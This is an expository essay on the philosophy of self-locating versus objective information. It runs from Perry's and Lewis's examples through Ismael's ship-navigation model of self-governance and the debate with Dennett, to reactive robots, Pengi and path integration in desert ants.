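# Self-locating and objective information: why a system that plans its own behaviour keeps the two apart

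## Information about the world and information about one's place in it

Self-locating information is information about where, when or who one is. Philosophers contrast it with objective information, which is true or false regardless of who holds it, where or when. The standard example comes from John Perry's "Frege on Demonstratives" (1977), in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library of Stanford University. He reads and believes a great deal there, including a detailed account of the library and a biography of himself. But he still does not know who or where he is until he is ready to say that this place is aisle five, floor six, of Main Library, and that he himself is Rudolf Lingens.

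In *So You Think You Exist?*, Jenann Ismael and John Pollock extend the story. Their Lingens wakes from a nap with his wallet gone, picks up the biography, and reads that Lingens once woke in the Stanford library in an amnesiac fog. He feels sorry for the man. They argue that even a complete history of the world would give him no clue to who he is, just as a city map is no use to a lost man who can't find himself on it. In their view, no further description from the biographer could have helped.

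If the book describes a bearded man in a plaid shirt reading this very biography, Lingens might work out who he is by looking down at his shirt. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, accepted that books may well help Lingens find his way home. Suppose Lingens learns that exactly one person in the world is ever in a certain perceptual situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five. He can then conclude who he is, but only because he already knows that he himself is in that situation. He learned this by looking around, and it was self-locating information from the start.

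The story has to be odder than it first appears, because Lingens stays ignorant only if he thinks a second bearded man in plaid might be reading a second copy somewhere. Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum warn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) that intuitions about cases this strange may be a poor basis for choosing a theory. More ordinary examples are better evidence, and there are many of them.

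### The map and the dot

Lewis joked that the Stanford library seems to have plenty of books but no little maps with a dot marked "location of this map". The layout of streets and buildings on a map is objective information, because it stays accurate whoever reads the map and wherever they carry it. The "you are here" dot on a board in a shopping mall gives self-locating information. *The Situated Self*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses Ismael's use of this example and describes the dot as picking out a place partly by being at that place. If workmen move the board to another entrance, it still shows every shop in the right position, but the dot is wrong.

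Words such as "I", "here" and "now" behave like the dot. Philosophers call them indexicals because their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. A person's "here" refers to a place simply because she is there, and she can think about the place without describing it. Ismael and Pollock add that "here" and "now" are closer to the moving pointer on a satellite navigation device, because their reference has to keep changing.

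Lewis thought nothing was wrong with a map that has no dot marking its owner's location. Leaving off the dot doesn't distort the picture of the countryside, as leaving off the railways would. The owner still can't find out from the map where they are, and drawing it in finer detail can't make up for that missing self-locating information. Lewis also mentions in passing that leaving off the dot makes the map fit to carry around.

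Objective information can be about the person who has it, as the information in Lingens's biography is about Lingens. An amnesiac also still has some self-locating information. Perry (2007), in *“Borges and I” and “I”*, retells, with some details of his own, a story by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier, George H., who performs heroic deeds in a battle, hits his head in a gully and loses both his memory and his identity tags. He later goes to graduate school and writes a thesis on the famous missing hero George H., without realising for quite a while that he is researching his own life. But when he is hungry in the hospital and sees a peanut butter sandwich, he knows that it is in front of him and that the mouth to put it in is his own.

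George H. lacks a connection between what he learns by looking and feeling and what anybody could look up under his name. Perry calls the second kind of information "detached", and says it is most useful once a person can attach it to something she is dealing with. A visitor may have read all about the Robert Frost Library at Amherst College. What she has read starts to guide her steps when she recognises the large brick building in front of her as that library. A system that keeps the two kinds of information apart therefore also needs a way to join them when it acts.

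### When and who, as well as where

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry defined "locating beliefs" as beliefs not only about where one is, but also about when it is and who one is. For place, he imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. If each ticked the sentences in it that he believed, they would tick the same ones, yet they disagree about where they are.

Perry's example about time is a professor who wants to be punctual for a department meeting and believes, correctly, that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why he moved when he did, because he had held it all along. He moved because he came to believe that the meeting starts now. This happens to everybody. Lewis gives a similar example of an insomniac who knows that he lies awake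 for the whole night of 13–14 February 1978, but at 3:49 still wonders what time it is.

Identity can matter even when two people share a place and a time. Perry pointed out that if you and I both believe that a bear is about to attack me, I roll up in a ball and you run for help. We agree about what is going to happen and to whom, so the difference in what we do seems to come from what each of us believes about which person he is.

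A system that plans has to update its information about time more often than its information about place or identity. Its location changes only when it moves, and it rarely has to revise its beliefs about who it is, but "it is now noon" goes out of date even if nobody does anything. "The meeting on 15 September starts at noon" doesn't go out of date in this way, because it names the date instead of relying on the present moment. Some self-locating information is also hard to spot because the sentence that expresses it contains no indexical word. Whether "It is raining" is true, for example, depends on the time and place, although the sentence looks like a plain report about the world.

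### Worlds, centres and credences

Philosophers make the distinction more precise using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that everything could be, including the past and future. On the account Lewis uses, an objective claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and someone who learns the claim rules out all the others. Lingens rules out more worlds as he reads, but he could rule out all but one and still not know which of its inhabitants he is.

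To represent what he is missing, one needs a finer set of possibilities. A centred world is a possible world together with one marked time and one marked individual in it, written as a triple (world, time, individual). The place comes along with these, because an individual at a time is normally somewhere in particular. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that science-fiction cases can make trouble for the triple. A time traveller standing beside her younger self would presumably need something finer.)

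Take a world that contains two people, Ann and Ben, and lasts two days, Monday and Tuesday. It has four centres: Ann on Monday, Ann on Tuesday, Ben on Monday and Ben on Tuesday. Now add a second world that is the same except that the boiler, which breaks on Tuesday in world 1, never breaks in world 2. That makes eight centred worlds. Suppose Ann wakes up so confused that she can't rule out any of the eight.

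| What Ann learns | Centres left in world 1 | Centres left in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 4 |
| The boiler breaks on Tuesday | 4 | 0 |
| Today is Tuesday | 2 | 2 |
| Both of these | 2 | 0 |
| Both, and "I am Ann" | 1 | 0 |

Objective information keeps or removes all the centres of a world together, while self-locating information can keep some of them and remove others. This is the only formal difference between the two, and it is all the table shows.

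Ann may also believe things to a degree. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. If she spreads her credence evenly over the eight possibilities, each gets 1/8, and she has credence 1/2 that the boiler breaks and credence 1/2 that today is Tuesday. The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization: on learning E, the new credence in H is the old credence in H given E, or

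P_new(H) = P(H and E) / P(E).

When Ann learns that the boiler breaks, her credence that today is Tuesday stays at (2/8) / (4/8), which is 1/2. When she learns instead that today is Tuesday, her credence that the boiler breaks also stays at 1/2. Neither kind of information affects the other in this example because her credence is spread evenly. Philosophers disagree sharply about what happens when one world gives the agent more centres than another.

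Conditionalization also has a difficulty with self-locating beliefs, because an agent who follows the rule can never stop being certain of something. This is harmless for a claim such as that lead has atomic number 82. But at half past eleven the professor is certain that it is not yet noon, and half an hour later he ought to be certain that it is. The rule cannot take him from the first belief to the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a general consensus has emerged that Bayesians, who model learning in this way, must amend or supplement the rule, though they have not agreed how. The difficulty suggests a difference between the two kinds of information, since an agent can keep adding to a record of dated facts but has to keep overwriting its record of what time it is.

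The last term, policy, means a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation it can distinguish. Suppose Ann has to put the bins out on Tuesday but not on Monday, and each morning she can neither tell which day it is nor remember the day before. Because she can't tell the two mornings apart, "put them out on Tuesday only" is not a policy she can follow. She can put them out on both mornings, on neither, or with some probability p each morning. Her chance of getting both days right is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. A calendar that showed her the day would raise that chance to 1, even though she would learn nothing new about the bins.

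### How the distinction entered philosophy

Castañeda began the modern discussion in the 1960s with a study of the pronoun "he" in sentences like "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire". Castañeda argued that nothing can replace this "he" without changing what the sentence means. An editor who has forgotten his job might know that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire without knowing that he is one himself. Lewis found similar arguments in Peter Geach's work from 1957 and in Arthur Prior's.

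Perry's 1977 paper used the point against the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that believing something meant grasping a thought, and that thoughts were in general available to anyone. If David Hume knew that he was Hume just by believing certain thoughts of this kind, then anyone could know that he himself was Hume by believing them too. In 1979 Perry responded to the problem by revising the account of the state a believer is in, and Lewis by revising the account of what is believed. Lewis also gave belief about oneself its standard Latin label, belief *de se*.

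In 1977, Perry also asked why anyone should care how a person grasps a thought, so long as he does grasp it. He offered only what he called "the barest suggestion" of an answer, which was that the way a person grasps a thought is what is tied to action. Ismael's work, from *The Situated Self* (2007) onwards, can be read as a much longer answer along the same lines. She asks what self-location does inside a system that has to find its way around. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011), a later summary of the book, describes a mind that builds one unified model of its environment and, in that model, keeps the way the world is separate from its own situation.

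### The claim, and two ways to deny it

Ismael (2010) states the claim in its most general form in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*. She calls a system self-governing if it pools its information in a model, locates itself in the model and uses the result to guide its behaviour. She holds that such a system has a picture of the world that does not depend on where the system is. It treats its own position as a free parameter, a value that can change while the rest of the model stays the same. This lets the system use stored information wherever it is and pursue its goals flexibly. For example, someone who has learned the way to the station as "second left, then right" can use that knowledge from only one front door, whereas someone with a map can start from anywhere, provided she knows where she is.

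This is a claim about what produces flexible planning, so it could turn out to be false. It would count against this claim if a system planned just as flexibly without an objective model, or if a system with a good objective model could act on it without a self-locating state. People have defended versions of both possibilities.

Those who doubt the need for an objective model can point to ants and to the robots that Rodney Brooks's laboratory built at MIT, both of which respond directly to their surroundings. Ismael grants that the robots are extremely fast across a wide range of environments, and that even in a self-governing system only a small fraction of behaviour benefits from going through the model. But she denies that systems like the ants and robots can adjust their whole pattern of responses on the spot or carry out complex plans that extend over time. How much behaviour requires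 either ability is partly an empirical question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept objective information but argue that self-locating states play no role in explaining action. Suppose a man's trousers catch fire. He and his friend can both believe that his trousers are on fire, and both want him to drop and roll. On their account, he rolls and his friend does not because only he can make that body roll. If they are right, a system needs objective beliefs, goals and a body it can move, but not information about which body that is.

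Ruth Millikan defended a much weaker claim in 1990, though it can look like the same denial. She imagined creatures that have no word like "I". Each has a private name that it uses in all its self-locating thoughts and no others. These creatures would have self-locating beliefs without indexicals. So a system with no "I" in its vocabulary might still represent its own place in the world, and to find out, one would have to look at how it uses the symbols it has.

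## A ship that steers by a map

Ismael builds her argument in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* around a ship that finds its position on a map and steers by the result. She counts the crew, instruments and computers as part of the ship. Anyone can watch how the crew uses the symbols that stand for the ship's own position. An earlier version of the argument, *Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006), takes the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had offered it half in jest as a model of how a mind represents itself. Edwin Hutchins had also used ship navigation, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), to show how a team can do together the thinking that no member does alone.

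### From readings to commands

Near a coast, the cycle starts when crew members on both sides of the ship sight landmarks and read off their compass bearings. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross or, since no reading is perfect, somewhere inside the small triangle that three lines form.

An officer or a computer then compares the plotted position with the destination. The map shows the coastline, channels and shoals, so the officer or computer can try out several routes on it and pick one. They then give a short order, such as a heading and a speed, and the crew sets the sails and rudder to follow it. The ship moves and the crew takes new readings, which differ from the last ones partly because of the order. If a current has also pushed the ship west, the new position shows that too, and the next order corrects for it.

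Ismael calls the part of this cycle that takes place on the map the "self-representational loop". It is a loop because each round of commands causes some of what the instruments register in the next round. The rounds can follow each other as closely as one likes. In the limit, map and ship change each other continuously, like two pendulums on one wall that shake each other through it. If m is the state of the map and s the state of the ship, then

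dm/dt = f(m, s) and ds/dt = g(s, m).

Neither equation can be solved without the other. The ship steers by the map, so a description of how the ship moves has to include the map. A clockmaker's plan also explains how a clock moves, but the clock runs without the clockmaker, so we can describe the plan and the clock separately.

The information comes together only on the map, and nobody aboard needs to know all of it. Each crew member follows a simple script, and Ismael lets us suppose that they recognise orders by their form without understanding them. The officers only partly understand their own tools.

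A map, in her sense, is any representation of the landscape that is not relative to the ship's location. It may be a sheet of paper or records in a computer with no screen. Early explorers drew their maps as they sailed, while a modern ship normally leaves port with a finished chart and only has to update its position.

This is how location becomes a free parameter. Write M for the map, x for the ship's position and g for its goal:

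course = plan(M, x, g).

Each new fix changes x but not M. A change of destination changes only g, and a report of a new wreck changes only M. The navigator can also set x to somewhere other than the ship's present position, for example to work out which way to steer if the ship is off the cape by dawn. Planning a voyage consists largely of setting x to positions ahead of the ship in this way.

A marker does little by itself, though, as Robert Rupert argued in his review of Ismael's *The Situated Self* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who knows which point on a chart is her own can't use the chart unless she also knows how its distances and directions correspond to those around her. A navigator gets these from the scale and the compass, so x has to include a heading as well as a place. Rupert also thought that Ismael said too little about what makes a marker self-locating. Ismael's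 answer is that the marker plays the right part in determining the system's movements. The pin on the chart represents the crew's own ship, not just some ship, because the crew steers from it. Rupert replied that this makes sense only if the system's goals already have a definite content. A ship meets that condition easily because the captain has named a port, but it is harder to meet in a theory of how minds come to have any content at all.

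### Responses that change with the situation

Ismael explains the map's usefulness in terms of response functions. A system's response function determines what it does given what it senses, and she distinguishes systems by how that function changes.

In the simplest systems, the response to a given input stays fixed, as in a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees. Ismael also includes in this group systems whose responses change because their parts wear out or because they follow an innate programme, as a developing frog does. These changes don't track anything in the systems' circumstances.

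Other systems adapt by conditioning. A dog whose owner always feeds it at the back door learns to run there when it hears the bowl. If the owner starts using the front door, the dog will eventually learn that too. Ismael calls a response function "attuned" to a parameter if the function varies with the parameter. Conditioning can attune a system to things that stay the same for much longer than the system takes to learn, but it can't attune a walking animal to its own location, which changes every few seconds.

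A self-governing system changes its response function immediately. Suppose the lookout reports a lighthouse due east. The right response may be to turn towards it if the ship is heading for a harbour just beyond the light, or to keep going if the ship is heading for a port further north. The captain can change the destination between sightings, and the same report will then lead to a different order without any retraining of the crew.

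Many creatures act appropriately in each place without any of this, because different places present different stimuli. An animal that drinks when it sees water and rests when it feels shade will drink at the pond and rest under the trees. Its behaviour fits its location even though its response function never changes. A flexible response function is useful when the same stimulus calls for different actions, depending on where the system is and what it is trying to reach.

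Mathematically, the ship has a fixed response function too if its position and goal count among the inputs, and the same holds for any deterministic machine. Ismael argues that a self-governing system's behaviour can vary in more ways than the stimulus does, but she admits in a note that this can't serve as a test, because nobody has a neutral way of measuring how complex a stimulus is. So to tell whether a system is self-governing, one can't just count its responses from outside. One has to find out how it is organised inside, and whether it has a part that can change as fast as its situation does.

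The same organisation helps with long-term plans. A ship on the second leg of a voyage has to act differently from a ship on the first, even in the same waters. Ismael points out that a map with a marker for the present position wouldn't explain why people also keep a record of their own past. She argues that someone who keeps such a record can make a promise, or carry out a long project part by part, because they know which parts they have already done.

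### What a map saves

Suppose a ship's computer stores 1,000 landmarks by their bearing and distance from the ship. A lighthouse is three miles due east and a chapel is three miles due north. After the ship sails four miles south, the lighthouse is five miles away on a bearing of about 37 degrees, and the chapel is seven miles away, still due north. The computer has to update all 1,000 entries. If it stores the landmarks on a map instead, their coordinates stay the same and it only has to update the ship's position.

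The first method may seem to work without a map. If the computer stores each landmark as miles east and miles north of the ship, the lighthouse goes from (3, 0) to (3, 4) and the chapel from (0, 3) to (0, 7). The second number rises by four for every landmark, so the computer can update the whole list with one shift.

It depends on what the computer does with the shift. It could rewrite all 1,000 entries after every move. Or it could leave the list as it was when the ship set out, keep a running total D of the ship's movements, and subtract D whenever it needs to know where a landmark is:

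position relative to the ship = position in the original list − D.

The original list then gives every landmark's position relative to the home port, where the ship started, and doesn't change as the ship moves. D is the ship's own position relative to the same point. The list is therefore a map, and D is the dot that marks the ship on it. Storing the shift once already separates the two kinds of information, whatever the programmer calls it.

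The map helps more with recovering from mistakes than with saving work, since a computer can rewrite 1,000 numbers in far less than a second. Suppose the crew loses track of the ship's movements in fog. With a map, they have lost only the ship's position, and they can recover it by sighting a few landmarks. With the rewritten list, every entry is wrong. They could sight one landmark and correct every entry by the same amount, but then they too would be treating the shift as a separate quantity.

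A map can also replace many stored instructions. On a square grid of 100 cells, any of which may be the destination, a table that lists the right move for every cell and every destination has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A system with a map needs the 100 cells, a pointer to where it is, another to where it is going, and a search procedure. A simple procedure writes 0 in the destination, 1 in each open cell next to it, 2 in each unnumbered open cell next to those, and so on until it reaches the system's own cell. The system then steps to a neighbouring cell whose number is one lower. The search numbers at most 100 cells.

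The difference in size between the table and the map grows with the grid. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the table has 100 million entries. The table is also harder to correct when the world changes. Suppose a wall with one gap divides the small grid in half. If someone closes the gap and opens another at the far end of the wall, the map needs correcting in two places. The table has 5,000 entries for journeys between the halves, and any of them may now be wrong. If the grid has ten doors, each of which may be open or shut, a table covering every case needs 1,024 times as many entries, more than ten million, while the map needs ten extra marks.

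AI researchers argued about such tables at the end of the 1980s. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", which *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines as functions from states to actions. A system with such a plan looks up its next action after each step instead of working out a sequence in advance. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, as it does with the doors. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply to Ginsberg, described Blockhead, a program without classical planning that efficiently solves a problem he had thought infeasible for universal plans. So a system without a planner doesn't necessarily need a giant table, because a few well-chosen rules may be enough.

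Another reason the grid example is weaker evidence for Ismael than it looks is that a system using the table needs to know where it is just as much as a system with a map does, because it has to find the entry for its own cell. If every cell looks different, its sensors can pick out the entry directly. The example does show that storing the layout once and working out moves from it takes much less memory than storing the moves themselves.

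### Termites and slime moulds

Many systems behave in an orderly way without a map or anything like one. Termites build elaborate mounds, although each termite responds only to its immediate surroundings. Slime moulds usually live as single cells, but when food runs short, the cells release a chemical called cAMP. Cells that it reaches produce more of it, and the chemical spreads in a spiral pattern. Each cell moves towards the highest concentration, so the cells gather at the centre of the spiral without any cell directing the others. There they form a stalk with a cap, which scatters spores.

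Ismael uses "self-organization" for order that arises in this way, from parts that each follow their own rules with no central coordination. She thinks information about the whole still reaches the parts of such systems. The spiral of cAMP depends on what all the cells are doing, and it guides each of them. A hydra, a small freshwater animal, can regrow a head or a tail after being cut in half because chemicals inside it vary in concentration along its body and switch on different genes.

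These systems don't collect that information in one place, combine it with what they have stored, and work out what to do. A given concentration of cAMP acts on a slime mould cell in the same way every time, whereas a sighting on the ship changes the plotted position, and what the ship does next depends on the rest of the map and on the goal.

Ismael illustrates the difference with an example. Someone who sees a line of ants crossing the kitchen can follow them to some spilled sugar and clean it up. No individual ant has information about where the sugar is in any useful sense, since each only follows a scent trail that earlier ants left. A self-governing system is in something like the person's position, except that it is watching its own parts instead of ants.

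### The dispute with Dennett

Dennett drew a different lesson from termites. A colony gets to know its territory and sends out raiding parties, but Dennett (1989) stressed in *The Origins of Selves* that it does so without supervision or a master plan. There is "no Oval Office in the anthill", and the queen is more a treasure to guard than a commander. He thought most systems on earth that seem to have a central controller have none. In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, he extended the comparison to the human brain, whose roughly 100 billion neurons are each "dumber than a termite" and more or less independent.

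Dennett accepted talk of beliefs and goals as a way of predicting behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent and asks what it would do, given what it believes and wants. The stance can be useful for a person, an amoeba or a rampaging crowd. But in a passage that Ismael quotes, he denied that there is any "theoretically motivated threshold" at which such descriptions become literally true rather than metaphorical.

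Dennett granted that people differ from ants in an important way, because people talk. A hermit crab is designed to get a shell, but it doesn't represent itself as having one. People constantly tell stories about themselves, to others and to themselves, and their listeners naturally suppose that the words come from a single agent. Dennett compared these stories to webs, which spiders spin without planning them. On his account, the self is a product of the stories, not their author.

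Ismael accepts a good deal of this. She agrees that there is no little person inside the head, and nobody on her ship has the whole plan either. She disagrees about what the self-description does, and compares three designs to show how:

- In a self-organizing system, information from the senses runs straight to separate motor systems.
- In a navigating system, the information comes together on a central map, goes through deliberation, and then guides movement.
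- In the design she attributes to Dennett, the information also comes together and goes through deliberation, but the result comes out only as talk, while other subsystems move the body.

Ismael finds the last design hard to believe. Machinery that pools information and weighs up reasons takes a lot of resources, and it doesn't usually evolve unless it makes a difference. This argument is not decisive, since a good story about oneself might be useful for impressing other people. But Dennett himself says that people tell stories for self-control as well as self-protection, and a story that helps someone control herself helps to guide her behaviour.

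Ismael's view of Dennett later softened. In the summary of her book, she wrote that his views as a whole were more equivocal than his remarks about ant colonies, and that his real target was the idea of an inner object in charge. *On Being Some-One* goes further, saying that nobody, Dennett included, denies in detail that people form a deliberative standpoint that can influence what they do. The remaining dispute is over whether there is a principled line between systems with such a standpoint and systems without one.

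Ismael says there is a difference between the ship and a termite colony. When the officers compare the ship's position with a port and choose a route, the ship literally has a goal and is working out how to reach it, because those steps take place and cause the ship to turn. Nothing in a termite colony plays the part of a goal in this way. She expects people to miss the difference if they look too closely, since up close every system consists of simple parts responding to their surroundings, or from too far away, where they see only responses.

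Because of this difference, a legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can give one order to the head office, but nobody can give an order to an ant colony.

The difference between self-organizing and self-governing systems can be real even if the line between them isn't sharp. In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, a later book, Ismael describes self-organizing systems that grow more complex until at some point they count as self-governing, which sounds gradual. An intermediate case might be an animal that keeps a map of its burrow and nothing else. But if a system's behaviour depends on an explicit goal and position, as the ship's does, then citing them explains what it does. Dennett would need more than intermediate cases to show that this is only a convenient way of talking.

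### What the arrangement costs

Ismael doesn't think every system should work like the ship. Self-organization is fast and efficient, and reflexes are often much better at guiding rapid movement, as Rodney Brooks's robots show. Maintaining and using a map takes a lot of computation, which makes sense only where a system gains from flexibility. This is why maps matter most for systems that move around.

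Even in people, the heart beats and the immune system fights infections without using a model of the world. Ismael says that her own examples of self-governance, including armies and the ship itself, are mixtures of central control and parts that run themselves. A bureaucracy that tried to run every activity from the central office would be at the far extreme of self-governance, but she doubts that anything could be wholly self-governing, because central control probably has to rest on parts that run themselves. In the summary of her book, she compares studying the mind only at the level of conscious planning to studying McDonald's through the minutes of its executive meetings.

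Ismael also allows that people may govern themselves by the map less than they think, and that some of what feels like deliberate choice may be self-organized behaviour they explain to themselves afterwards.

Ismael says that the model could be more like a running program, which depends on the whole computer and has no component of its own. It need not be a little picture, or even a separate part of the brain. This makes her claim harder to test, because failing to find a control centre in the brain doesn't count against it. The system still needs something that stays the same as it moves, something else that keeps track of where it is, and a process that uses both to guide action. Ismael thinks that existing accounts of how the brain might do this are too speculative to count as evidence either way, and she leaves open the empirical question of how many other animals model themselves at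 all.

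## Ants and robots that act without a map

Many animals and some robots get around well without anything like a map. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could come from machines that link sensing directly to action. If he was right, an intelligent system doesn't need an objective model, and a system without one has nothing on which to mark its own position.

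Most robots of the time used a camera to build a model of the room, planned their actions from the model and then carried them out. This was slow, and if someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks instead built robots out of layers that all run at once. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places it can see. Each layer reads the sensors for itself, and a higher layer can override a lower one. If the higher layers fail, the robot still avoids walls.

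Herbert, a robot from the same laboratory, collected drinks cans from people's offices. One part of it drove towards anything that looked like a table, and another lined the robot up with anything that looked like a can. The arm reached out whenever the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. No part sent the next any information about what to expect, so if a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the hand closed on that too. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to store the can's location, which could go out of date.

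Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it completing a whole trip without a mistake. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) says that later agents, trained without an explicit model, have largely borne out Brooks's view by handling a wide range of tasks. Brooks also claimed less than his slogan suggests. A later history of the idea, which borrows his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as saying that his robots could have "partial models of the world". He rejected explicit goals and the representation schemes of traditional AI.

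### Pengi and the bee it is attacking

Philip Agre and David Chapman (1987) applied similar ideas to an arcade game. Their paper *Pengi* describes a program whose activity looks planned although it has no explicit model of the world. In the game, the player moves a penguin around a maze of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee that gets close enough kills the penguin, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a cube into it.

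A conventional program would give every bee a name, such as BEE-34, and track its location. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, called this objective representation, because the name picks out the same bee whatever the player is doing. Pengi uses what Agre called deictic representation, which represents things by their relation to the player and their role in what the player is doing. It keeps track of "the-bee-I-am-attacking", which may be BEE-34 at one moment and BEE-35 the next. Pengi never has to tell the two bees apart, because the same tactics work for both.

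When no cube lines up with a bee, Pengi can attack in two kicks. It kicks one cube into another so that the first cube stops in line with the bee, then moves the penguin behind that cube and kicks it again. To see where a cube will stop, Pengi puts a visual marker on it, sweeps along the direction of travel, and puts a second marker on the first thing in the way. Pengi makes the second kick because it sees a cube in line with a bee, and would do the same if the cube had always been there. It doesn't store the two kicks as a plan. If a bee knocks the cube away before the second kick, Pengi looks for something else to do.

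This is easier for Pengi than it would be for a robot in a building, because Pengi can find out where things are by looking at the screen, which shows the maze with the penguin in it. Agre denied that this image was a world model, because it records only patterns of light and, for most viewers, depends on where they stand. But he admitted that Pengi's viewpoint never changes and that "Nothing is ever behind it". The screen does much of what a chart with a marked position does for a ship, so Pengi may not need a map of its own only because the game supplies one.

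Chapman's main complaint about world models in *Penguins Can Make Cake* was that they consist mostly of irrelevant detail. For example, someone digging a block out from under a pile of junk doesn't care what the junk is. This objection applies to complete models more than to models in general. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Chapman also granted that many tasks require plans, and that Pengi can play only one game, doesn't improve with practice and misses some kinds of novelty.

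Agents can also make their surroundings easier to act in. Someone who always hangs her keys by the door doesn't have to keep track of them. Agre and Horswill argue in *Lifeworld Analysis* that a theory of how agents cope should include such conventions, because they reduce how much an agent has to compute.

### The enactivist objection

Some philosophers, known as enactivists, object to internal models on principle. They hold that thinking consists in an organism's interaction with its environment. *An Enactivist-Inspired Mathematical Model of Cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) sets out five tenets of the view. One is that the brain has no states with content, meaning states that represent the world correctly or incorrectly. Enactivists instead explain what an organism does now by its history of interactions. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether an ant's internal map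 is accurate, because the ant has no such map.

Weinstein and colleagues don't defend this position. They take it as a starting point and ask what mathematics would suit it. Their main notion, sufficiency, applies to ways of grouping the states of an agent and its surroundings under labels. Write L(x) for the label of state x, and x∗u for the state that follows when the agent does u. The labelling is sufficient if

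L(x) = L(y) implies L(x∗u) = L(y∗u), for every action u.

If two states share a label, taking the same action in both must lead to states that also share a label. An observer can then predict the next label from the current one and the action, without attributing any beliefs to the agent. Weinstein and colleagues prove that if a labelling fails this test, there is exactly one minimal way to repair it by splitting labels.

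The objection is weaker in the case of the ship. Weinstein and colleagues limit their model to what enactivists call "basic minds", and note that even radical enactivists allow for representation outside them. An enactivist can therefore accept that a navigator's chart represents the coast. The enactivist can also accept that something inside an insect changes as it walks, but will deny that this represents the insect's position.

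### The ant's running vector

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages alone on the salt pans of Tunisia, often more than a hundred metres from its nest and with almost no landmarks. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe how it gets home by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its own movements. The ant gets its direction mainly from the light of the sky, and its distance partly from counting steps. If p is its position relative to the nest, then a stretch of length d at an angle θ from east changes p as follows:

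p_new = p_old + d(cos θ, sin θ).

The vector that leads home is −p. An ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north has p = (30, 40), so its nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. The ant doesn't need to remember the route it took. The ship's computer kept the same kind of running total, but it also had a list of landmark positions to subtract the total from.

The total is correct only if the ant does all its own travelling. Voegeli and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner carried ants from a feeder to the entrance of their own nest. Despite the smell of the nest and the nestmates rushing in and out, the ants ran away from the entrance, in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. An ant's total returns to zero only when the ant has gone inside.

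Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, repeated the test with more controls. They caught ants at a feeder 12 metres from the nest and let them run two metres of the way home in a distant field. Then they released the ants half a metre downwind of their own nest, in the plume of carbon dioxide that ants normally follow to the entrance. More than 90% ignored the plume and ran on. When ants had first run the full homeward distance in the distant field, 97% followed the plume. Some ants had to wait up to two hours in the sun before their release, and about three-quarters of the survivors still ran past their nest.

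This makes sense for an ant that nobody has picked up. Every nest gives off carbon dioxide, and ants attack intruders from other colonies. An ant that smells a nest with ten metres left to go has probably found the wrong one.

An ant that reaches the end of its vector without finding the nest searches in widening loops, building up a new vector as it goes. Spehr and colleagues waited until this vector was also ten metres long, then released the ants downwind of their nest. This time 70% went in. The ants therefore responded differently to the same plume at the same vector length, depending on whether they were heading home or searching.

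Path integration attunes the ant to its own location, which Ismael says conditioning can't do. As the ant walks, its response to the plume changes without new learning. Ismael counts the same ability among the ship's advantages.

### Whether insects have maps

Voegeli and colleagues showed that desert ants can take a new shortcut between two familiar places by path integration alone. Biologists have long treated such shortcuts as the mark of a cognitive map, a single internal layout of an animal's surroundings. The researchers trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres from the nest at an angle of 45 degrees to the direction of A. The ants ran in channels whose walls hid everything but a strip of sky. The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel at A that ran past the position of B, 4.1 metres from A.

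Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side of the starting point, and the ants then searched more towards B. Ants that knew only feeder A searched equally in both directions. The strip of sky also distorts an ant's compass in a known way, and the ants' searches shifted as expected from this distortion. Voegeli and colleagues think that an ant that finds nothing at A recalls the stored vector for B and walks until its running total matches that vector. This walk equals the stored position of B minus the ant's current position, the same subtraction that the ship's computer used to find a landmark.

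Two feeder positions measured from the nest already amount to a map in Ismael's sense, though the researchers conclude that ants don't need a map. These ants have a very small map and a running record of where they are on it. They seem to lack a way to correct that record by recognising a place. Preliminary tests found no sign that an ant carried from the nest to one familiar feeder can head straight for another. If a stored vector and the running record disagree at a place the ant knows, the ant follows the running record, whereas a ship's crew would take new bearings.

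Ants also steer by visual cues where there are any, but this too can be fragile. In *Landmarks or panoramas*, experimenters caught homing ants just before they reached the nest and put them back at the feeder, and the ants readily ran the route again. None of 23 ants found the nest after the experimenters removed the large landmark near it, and none of 31 did after they moved the landmark to one side.

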